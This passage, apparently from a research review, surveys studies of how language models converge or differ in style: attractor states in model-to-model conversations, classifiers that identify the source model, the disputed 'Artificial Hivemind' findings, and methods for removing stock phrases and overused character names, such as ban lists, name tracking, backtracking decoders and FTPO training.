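Conversations can also drift towards a particular theme. Anthropic reported this in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, after letting copies of the model talk to each other. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in over 90% of the Opus 4 conversations the two copies went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to exchanging symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that the conversations tend to move towards and stay in. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers,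 Bowman and Fish, opens with a sample that includes the line "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports 60-message conversations with seven newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. So the state isn't specific to Anthropic's models, and it doesn't appear in every Claude model.

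The method may have made this ending look more common than it is. The prompt invited the models to explore freely, which may encourage philosophy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the conversations, including its own, into six phases that end in spiritual and symbolic language, so it had no label for conversations that settled into something else. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from any particular model. But three of the seven models mostly did not reach it under the same conditions, so the model must matter too.

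Conversations with a set topic end differently. Ko and Geiping had copies of a model debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns and compared the embeddings of their final messages. They conclude that each model has its own end region, because the distance from its endings to the nearest other model's was larger than the spread of its own endings. The score they use can't show this, because it compares squared distances and would equal 2 even for two models whose endings were spread identically around the same point. Four of the eight models they list scored below 2.

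Their other results are more convincing. Repeated runs with selected models ended in similar places, and the models' styles differed. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others. When two different models debated, each usually moved toward its partner's typical ending. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 27%.

A popular but unproven explanation for the spiritual ending is that each copy answers its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every message contained 5% more expressions of gratitude than the one before, message 60 would contain about 18 times as many as the first. This resembles the way a verbatim loop strengthens itself. Ko and Geiping also found, however, that when models discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a stable level instead of becoming more and more extreme.

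Some researchers connect such states with consciousness. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep focusing on their own processing. The models then described subjective experience in similar terms, and the paper notes that several theories of consciousness also give self-reference a central role. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) questions spiritual interpretations of Anthropic's result. In both cases, the researchers observed only text. Models from different developers train on much of the same human writing about meditation and the self, which could make their descriptions similar whether or not they experience anything.

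## Can a model be recognised by its habits, and how alike are different models?

When copies of the same model talk to each other, the conversation often drifts towards spiritual language, and the language is similar for models from different developers. This suggests the models have a lot in common, but a program can usually identify which model wrote an ordinary answer.

### Telling five assistants apart

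Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same set of prompts. They fine-tuned an embedding model to identify which model wrote an answer, training it on 10,000 answers per model and testing it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

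Classifiers trained on one set of prompts to tell apart four open chat models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) still identified the correct model for 88 to 99% of answers to other sets. Decoding settings were much harder to detect. A classifier for telling which of two sampling methods had produced a Llama answer was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To find out where the signature lies, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The figures therefore show how much information about the source remains in the text, and not which clues the original classifier used:

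| What the classifier received | Five assistants | Four open chat models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
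| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The classifier did well even on shuffled words, so word choice alone is enough for a good guess at the model. ChatGPT used "certainly", "such as" and "overall" more than the others. Claude used "according to" and "based on", and used very common words like "the" and "and" less often. The classifier was about 50% accurate from the first token of an answer alone, which fits the earlier finding that post-training changes the opening of an answer most.

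Formatting is also a strong clue, but the classifier works well without it. ChatGPT often bolded the key points in its lists, while many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headers. When Sun and colleagues instructed the open chat models to write plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. The signature seems to consist of many overlapping clues, so the classifier can still use the others when one is removed.

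The paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude from them that meaning plays a larger role than exact wording, but a translation can also keep an answer's length, lists, order of points and level of detail, none of which is quite the same as meaning. Accuracy fell to 58.1% with one-paragraph summaries, which remove most of these features. That is still almost three times the rate for guessing, so the assistants probably differ somewhat in what they mention.

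### Do related models share a signature?

In an earlier study, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) treated each model as an author with its own style. Their simple classifier, which counts short runs of words, letters and grammatical categories, separated texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude fairly well, with an average score of 0.91 out of 1.

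Models from the same family often had similar fingerprints. LLaMA models of different sizes used grammatical categories at very similar rates, although models from BigScience, a research collaboration, differed a lot from each other. Fine-tuning for chat changed a model's fingerprint, moving its rates slightly closer to those of human writers, but detectors identified chat models more easily than base models.

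Sun and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes also write alike. Their classifier identified which of four sizes had produced an answer 59.8% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. It told the 14B and 32B models apart only 63.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but it distinguished the 7B model from its own base version 96.8% of the time. Post-training seems to change a model's recognisable habits much more than doubling its size does.

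*A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith et al., 2025) also describes identifying the source model as relatively straightforward. It is harder when a person wrote the first draft. In *Beyond Via* (2026), models polished existing abstracts of academic papers, and a classifier based on the method of Sun and colleagues identified the right model about 80 to 90% of the time when there were two candidates and about 60% of the time when there were four. Much of the wording in a polished abstract is presumably still the author's. The classifier also fairly often mistook human-written abstracts for a model's work.

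All these tests used a fixed list of candidates, so a classifier trained on five assistants will attribute a sixth assistant's answer to one of the five. Unfamiliar models are also a problem for detectors that only separate human from machine text. McGovern and colleagues found that these detectors missed many more machine-written texts when the texts came from a model outside the training data, while a change of subject made no clear difference.

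### The Artificial Hivemind

By contrast, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models independently arrive at much the same answers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School.

Researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, had 25 models answer each one 50 times, and compared the answers' embeddings. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

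Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though this match is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight models, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

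### What the re-evaluation found

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute several of these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They start with the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, who asked models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

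Schaeffer and colleagues put the request to 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They also labelled 2,150 answers that the original authors had shared, of which 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% involved weaving. So both sets of answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two main clusters.

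This corrects the description, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. Some of the variety in the new answers came from models that offered several metaphors, and 85.1% of the answers that settled on one used a river. However, time was an unusually favourable example for showing similarity, because it was the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, on the original paper's measure of similarity within a model.

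Their second objection is to the comparison with unrelated requests. An answer about a religion and an answer about oxygen will have little in common whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways, which gives the ranges in this table:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
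|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same request, all pairs | not given | 61% |

The 61% comes from a test in the original paper that used a sampling method intended to increase variety. It is about two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. But a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers express the same idea.

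The stricter comparison could also be too strict. The pairs with different ideas all come from language models, so any style that models share when they write about a topic raises the similarity of those pairs too. Neither study has answers from people, which would help to settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

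People might well choose the river too, since the metaphor goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. We can't tell whether a model that mentions rivers very often is matching human writing or exaggerating it unless we know how often people mention them.

The count of eight models has the same problem. If answers didn't differ systematically between models, each model would have a chance of about $(24/25)^{50}$, or 13%, of being absent from a group of 50, so about 22 of the 25 models would appear. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, and they leave open whether one exists.

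### How models can be both alike and recognisable

The high accuracy of the classifiers doesn't contradict the convergence that Jiang and colleagues report. Suppose two models each write 100 metaphors about time (the figures are made up):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compares time to a river | 80 | 80 |
| Begins with "Certainly" | 90 | 10 |

The two models open their answers differently but have the same ideas. Guessing Model A whenever an answer begins with "Certainly" is right 90% of the time, while guessing from the metaphor alone is right half the time. If you pick one answer from each model, both will mention a river 64% of the time, the same as for two random answers from Model A.

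The differences can also be much smaller than this. Suppose Model A uses each word on a list in 60% of its answers and Model B uses each in 40%, with every word occurring independently of the others. Checking one word identifies the model 60% of the time. If you check 25 words and guess Model A when more than half are present, you will be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 words about 98%. Real words don't occur independently, so a classifier would need more of them, but an answer of several hundred words contains plenty to check. An accuracy of 97% shows that the differences between models are reliable, but they could still be slight.

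Sun and colleagues also measured word overlap between answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.50 for answers from different assistants and 0.66 for answers from the same one. Different assistants therefore shared a good deal of their wording, even though the classifier could identify their answers almost perfectly.

### Shared words and family words in poems

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), a larger study, shows both kinds of habit in the same texts. Sixteen open models wrote 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. The researchers also had models write the requests, about 70,000 in all, to avoid relying on one wording.

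Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other common words and phrases were each typical of a single model family. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53% of the poems by Gemma models and in at most 2% of those by any other model. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Models from different families sometimes wrote nearly the same line. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 with "Cold steel walls confine". But poems of the same form on the same subject generally shared more words when they came from one model than when they came from several. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that all the models collapse, but in different ways.

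In 1,442 human poems, the most common 1% of content words accounted for 24.9% of word occurrences (counting each word once per poem), compared with 46 to 61% in the models' poems. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% is a longer list and covers more of the text.

### Is the likeness growing?

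Two studies of news writing seem to disagree about how newer models are changing. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. They analysed the results with a detailed grammar of English that linguists had built by hand, and measured variety with entropy, which the Vendi score also uses.

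The newspaper's own paragraphs used a wider range of sentence constructions than any model did, and their variety hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Models from 2023, such as the first LLaMA models, came closer to that range than newer ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used fewer names, dates and measurements and more participial phrases, such as "killing all on board". The two generations of models differed even more in their variety of word types, which the grammar defines by how words combine with others. The 2023 models used a wider variety of these types than the journalists did.

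However, the older models were all base models, while the newer ones had all gone through instruction tuning. Only the newer models were prompted to write as a professional journalist. The study can't separate the effect of a new generation from that of post-training, and other evidence suggests that post-training alone could produce such a drop. The study also measures variety within each model's output, and two models could each become less varied while becoming less similar to each other.

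Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing* reprints a 2026 comparison by *The Economist*, which had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write their own versions of its articles. The comparison covered 1.2 million words. All four assistants used longer sentences, fewer commas, and more long words and nominalisations than the journalists did. Only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used fewer than anyone else in the study. ChatGPT and Claude used constructions such as "not X but Y" more often than Gemini, Grok or human writers did.

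Some of the shared traits may come from the set-up. The prompts were AI-generated summaries of the articles, so all four assistants started from a model's wording. They also couldn't consult the web, which may explain why they didn't quote experts. The article gives the lack of quotations as one reason for the sparse punctuation.

*The Economist* reports that AI writing becomes more similar to human prose with every update. This could be compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Gude and colleagues, because the article compared how often writers use particular features, and a model can match the human average on each one while varying less around it. The article also reports that ChatGPT used an em dash in almost every sentence until recently. If such a strong habit can disappear within a few updates, a classifier trained on last year's answers may no longer recognise the model.

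### Where does the likeness come from?

Models could resemble each other because they are trained on the same text, on outputs from the same teacher models, or on ratings from people with the same tastes. The evidence is strongest for teacher models, because Sun and colleagues tested their influence directly.

They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-generated conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen 2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. At least for small models, the recognisable habits come mostly from the model that generated the fine-tuning data rather than from the base model.

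It is harder to tell which commercial models have shared a teacher. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish five models, then gave the classifiers answers from a sixth. The classifiers attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, perhaps because Grok learned from ChatGPT's output, or perhaps because they had to choose one of the five and ChatGPT has the least unusual style. They also attributed 76% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic text. Those two models both came out in December 2024, so neither is likely to have taught the other, but they may have shared a teacher.

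Shared pretraining text probably matters too. The base models in the table above were harder to tell apart than their chat versions, as one would expect if they had learned from similar web pages. But base models also write less consistently, which makes any author harder to identify. Jiang and colleagues left testing base models on their open-ended requests to future work. Shared human text could explain the river metaphor, but it explains Elias and the lighthouse much less well, because they were hundreds of times as common in stories by four developers' models as in published novels.

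The evidence that raters make models alike is mostly indirect. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to rate vague answers and jargon more highly than people do. If several developers train against reward models with the same bias, their models will move in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues found that people often disagree about which of two open-ended answers is better. They collected 25 human judgements for each item, and reward models' scores matched the average judgement less closely when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model that always scores one of several equally good answers highest could push every model trained against it towards that answer. However, the match would be weaker in such a test even for an unbiased reward model, because random errors affect the ranking more when the true differences are small.

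A direct test would resemble the one for teachers. Researchers could train two different models against the same reward model and see whether a classifier has more trouble telling them apart afterwards. They could also train two copies of one model against reward models built from different groups of raters. None of these studies ran either experiment.

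## What happens when developers or users try to remove a habit?

The habits that make a model recognisable can also irritate readers, so developers and users try to remove them. The simplest way is to forbid certain words, but how well this works depends on what the model writes instead. Character names are a good test case because a program can easily extract and count them.

### New names replace the banned ones

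Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and compared several ways of reducing repeated names. The table gives the collision probability for each method, split into known names (those already common in a model's ordinary stories) and emergent ones. The figures are rounded averages for 19 of the models:

| Method | Known | Emergent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
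| Ordinary prompt | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| List of 20 banned names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Strict tracking of names across stories | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The ban list of each model's 20 most common names almost eliminated those names, but others took their place. Ministral 3 14B used "Elias" 30 times in about 200 ordinary stories. When the list banned "Elias", the model used "Veyra" 42 times.

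In a study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a ban list cut total repetition by more than three quarters, although they conclude that such lists merely displace it. Known repetition dropped by 6.8 percentage points and emergent repetition rose by about 1.2, so new names replaced less than a fifth of what the list removed.

The larger loss was in naturalness. The share of characters whose first name appears in official name records fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German stories. The models had started to invent names such as "Thalric" and "Zorion".

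Llama 3.3 70B, the model missing from the table, got worse. It rarely named its characters until it received the ban list, and then it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. Its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%, although the first figure comes from only about 30 characters. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names raised the models' collision probability by 1.1 points on average, which could be due to chance.

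### How name tracking works

In the tracking method, the model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters. It then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set. A separate program gives every name $n$ the score

$$s(n) = \max\big(B(n), R(n)\big)$$

where $B(n)$ is the name's share of characters in the model's ordinary stories and $R(n)$ is its share in the current series. The strict version picks the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. A name that was rare in ordinary stories but has reached 3% in the current series is therefore ruled out.

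Most of the improvement occurs even without tracking. Across all 20 models, adding the names in a second step lowered collision probability by 4.3 points. Requesting five sets with probabilities, but without tracking, lowered it by 6.2 points, and strict tracking lowered it by 6.7. Tracking matters more for models that use one name very often. Without it, "Elara" made up 9 to 12% of Qwen 3.5 9B's characters throughout a series of 209 stories.

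The 0.4% figure also depends on counting full names. The study treats "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names, and roughly 40% of the names from this method have two parts, compared with 3 to 5% in ordinary stories. Counting only first names raises the figure to 1.0%, hardly better than the reviewer's 1.1%.

Tracking kept the names more natural than the ban list did, and 44% of its English names and 42% of its German ones appeared in the official records. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, while the ban list used 1.3 times as many. Three readers, including the study's first author, compared some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. They tended to judge the tracked names more natural and the stories from the ordinary prompt more creative, but they made too few comparisons to rule out chance.

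### Em dashes in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Developers can remove a habit for everyone when they release a new model. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, compared articles by ten models with human-written web articles on the same 9,974 topics. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. The number of recurring patterns Graphite found fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548.

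Graphite counts a word, short phrase or phrase with gaps as a pattern if it reaches a minimum frequency and the model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers do. Removing the em dash could hardly change the total number of patterns, because the em dash is only one feature. The total also does not reflect how strong each habit is, so a phrase that falls from 20 times the human rate to three times still counts as a pattern.

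*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 already used em dashes about as often as people did. This is Graphite's own account of the study, written before it added Opus 5.5. Removing the em dash therefore put Opus 5.5 much further from the human rate, though its overall choice of words moved closer to that of the human articles.

Some other phrases became less common, while others became more common. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. Graphite found about 3,700 patterns in GPT-6 Astra's articles and slightly fewer in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only 45% of all the patterns found in either model appeared in both. If both had 3,700, about 1,400 patterns disappeared between the two versions and about as many new ones appeared. Astra used a group of well-known AI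 expressions 29% less often than people did, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people.

Graphite is a search marketing company, not an academic research group, but it has published its data for others to check. Every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask for a human style or tell the model to avoid known habits. The results therefore describe how the models write web articles by default. They might differ with another prompt, and they don't cover fiction or conversation.

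They also can't show what changed in training. Druck guesses that developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them. Anthropic openly discourages some habits. For example, its system prompt for the Claude app tells the model to avoid lists in reports. Anthropic also calls writing that uses metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement "mannered prose". Graphite had Opus 5 score articles for mannered prose, and the average was 16.8 for Opus 5's own articles, 10.6 for Opus 5.5's and 6.7 for human ones.

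### Asking for several answers

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Verbalized sampling, which the name-tracking method uses to get its candidates, also works for other kinds of answer. The user asks for five jokes instead of one, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for one joke can give the same one every time, but a list of five has to contain some alternatives.

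Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared verbalized sampling with ordinary prompting and with two kinds of fine-tuning. Each model wrote 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were:

| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

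Diversity here is the average embedding distance between stories for the same prompt, multiplied by 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged the quality. Verbalized sampling improved both diversity and quality compared with an ordinary prompt. The same was true for a Llama model and for a second set of prompts.

PRISM, a training method, scored 6 to 9 points higher on quality than verbalized sampling. It fine-tunes the model on several deliberately different answers to each prompt. It also adds random noise to the embeddings of certain special tokens, so that different noise can lead to different answers. When Xu and colleagues left out the noise, diversity fell only from 41.4 to 40.1, but quality fell from 51.0 to 41.8. The varied examples therefore seem to account for most of the diversity. Unlike verbalized sampling, PRISM requires access to the model's weights and good answers from other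 models.

Asking for a simple list of answers may provide much of the benefit of verbalized sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question, asking either for one answer at a time or for as many as possible in a single list. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. The best model for each kind of prompt reached 18.5% with single answers and 23.8% with lists. Part of the gain from verbalized sampling therefore probably comes from listing the answers, and it isn't clear how much the stated probabilities add.

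Answers in a list scored lower in quality, on average, than an answer to a single request, and the scores fell as the list went on. A user who needs one good answer may do better to ask for just one.

Prompting also doesn't restore all the variety that post-training removes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the names, places, genres and other elements varied in stories by Qwen and Llama models. Asking for several stories at once increased the variety, but the instruction-tuned models' stories still varied less than those of their base versions.

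### Blocking phrases during decoding

Raising the temperature or loosening top-p to get more variety often fails. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They took the possible next tokens at a point in a text, let the model complete the text after each one, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. The model's ranking mixed good tokens with bad ones, so any rule that keeps only the top tokens must either exclude many good ones or admit some bad ones.

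The losses multiply over a long text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of 20 positions, only about 1% of the good texts remain possible. The measurements covered at most three tokens in a row, so they don't show how large the loss is for a whole story.

A more selective approach is to block particular phrases. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, wrote a program that waits until a banned phrase is complete, goes back to its first token and lowers that token's probability:

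$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The setting $s$ runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a nearly complete ban). The model then samples again from the adjusted probabilities, excluding tokens far less likely than the most likely one.

A moderate setting still allows a banned word when the text needs it. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still about a twentieth as likely, so the program discards "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry".

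Banning the first token of each phrase is much cruder, because it also blocks many harmless words that start with the same token. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method reduced Gemma 3 12B's writing score from 68 to 28 out of 100, while the backtracking program removed all the patterns and slightly raised the score. In a small Qwen model's output, the program also eliminated the "not X, but Y" constructions it searched for.

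The program needs access to the model's token probabilities, and it slows generation. It reduced the text generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though Paech and colleagues say most users would need far shorter lists. The perfect removal rate covers only the patterns on the list. A model that can't write "not X, but Y" might write "less X than Y" more often, and the study didn't measure such replacements.

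### Training a model not to use a phrase

To avoid the slowdown, Paech and colleagues also developed a training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the preferred tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, relative to the rejected token's. The weight of each preferred token $c$ in training is

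$$w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the token's lead over the rejected token, $m$ is the target lead, and the clamp keeps the result between 0 and 1. With the default target of 2, a token with no lead has full weight, one with a lead of 1 has half, and one with a lead of 2 or more has none. A lead of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two other terms keep all the logits close to their original values.

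Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with FTPO and with ordinary DPO on the same examples:

| Training | Banned patterns | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Long-story quality | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
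| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO removed fewer patterns than FTPO and damaged the writing more. The limits on FTPO were essential. In another test, training without the target lead removed 98% of the patterns but reduced writing quality to 19.6. Training with much stronger limits preserved quality but removed only 56% of the patterns.

The method works less well on some models. Paech and colleagues changed only the final layer of Llama 3.3 70B, which was prone to repetition after this kind of training, and removed 66% of the patterns. All the quality scores come from other models, and the researchers recommend repeating the test with human raters.

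In the character-name study, a larger Gemma model with this training had a collision probability of 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary version. "Elara" was no longer among its three most common names, but "Tiber" was still the most common, with 47 uses instead of 68. The trained model also repeated its most common English sentence openings about half as often. Its most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before, so training against a habit in one language may not remove it in another.

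### Separating what to write from how to write it

FTPO needs a list of habits to remove. Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss of variety in the first place. They put short annotations, such as the topic, genre and main event, in front of the documents used for pretraining, so the model learns to write an annotation and then a matching text. During SFT, the model practises writing an answer that fits a given annotation, but training doesn't score the annotation itself. When someone uses the model, it writes an annotation first and then the answer:

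$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

$R$ is the probability of annotation $z$ given prompt $x$, and the annotations should stay as varied as in pretraining. $Q$, the part that SFT changes, is the probability of answer $y$ given $x$ and $z$.

In stories by a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the base model and ordinary SFT. Springer and colleagues also report a better balance between diversity and quality. But only a developer who annotates the documents and trains a model from the start can use this method. It probably does less for habits of style, because SFT still teaches the model how to write each answer. A story about a farm instead of a lighthouse could still contain the same stock phrases.

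### Can a model be too varied?

More variety isn't always an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how alike a model's answers are with how alike human answers are, using the ratio

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

where $C$ is the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, or their average similarity. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too varied, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

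The study tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On survey questions, three of them had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. At 0.74, the programs resembled each other about a quarter less than human solutions did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved both the high and the low ratios towards 1.

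This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' finding that more SFT examples made answers less varied. The results probably differ because their instruction data was narrower than the pretraining text, while the survey answers came from many different people.

The paper also proves that a model close enough to its target must have about the right amount of variety:

$$|C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

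KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones, as in the KL penalty. The guarantee is loose in practice, because a KL of only 0.01 still allows a difference of 0.1, more than the entire 7.3% collision probability of names in ordinary stories.

Fine-tuning of this kind requires many human answers to similar prompts. These exist for surveys and programming exercises but are harder to collect for everyday requests. Without them, it is hard to tell when a remedy has gone too far. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that their strict tracking method reuses names less often than human fiction does, and they do not determine how much repetition would be natural.
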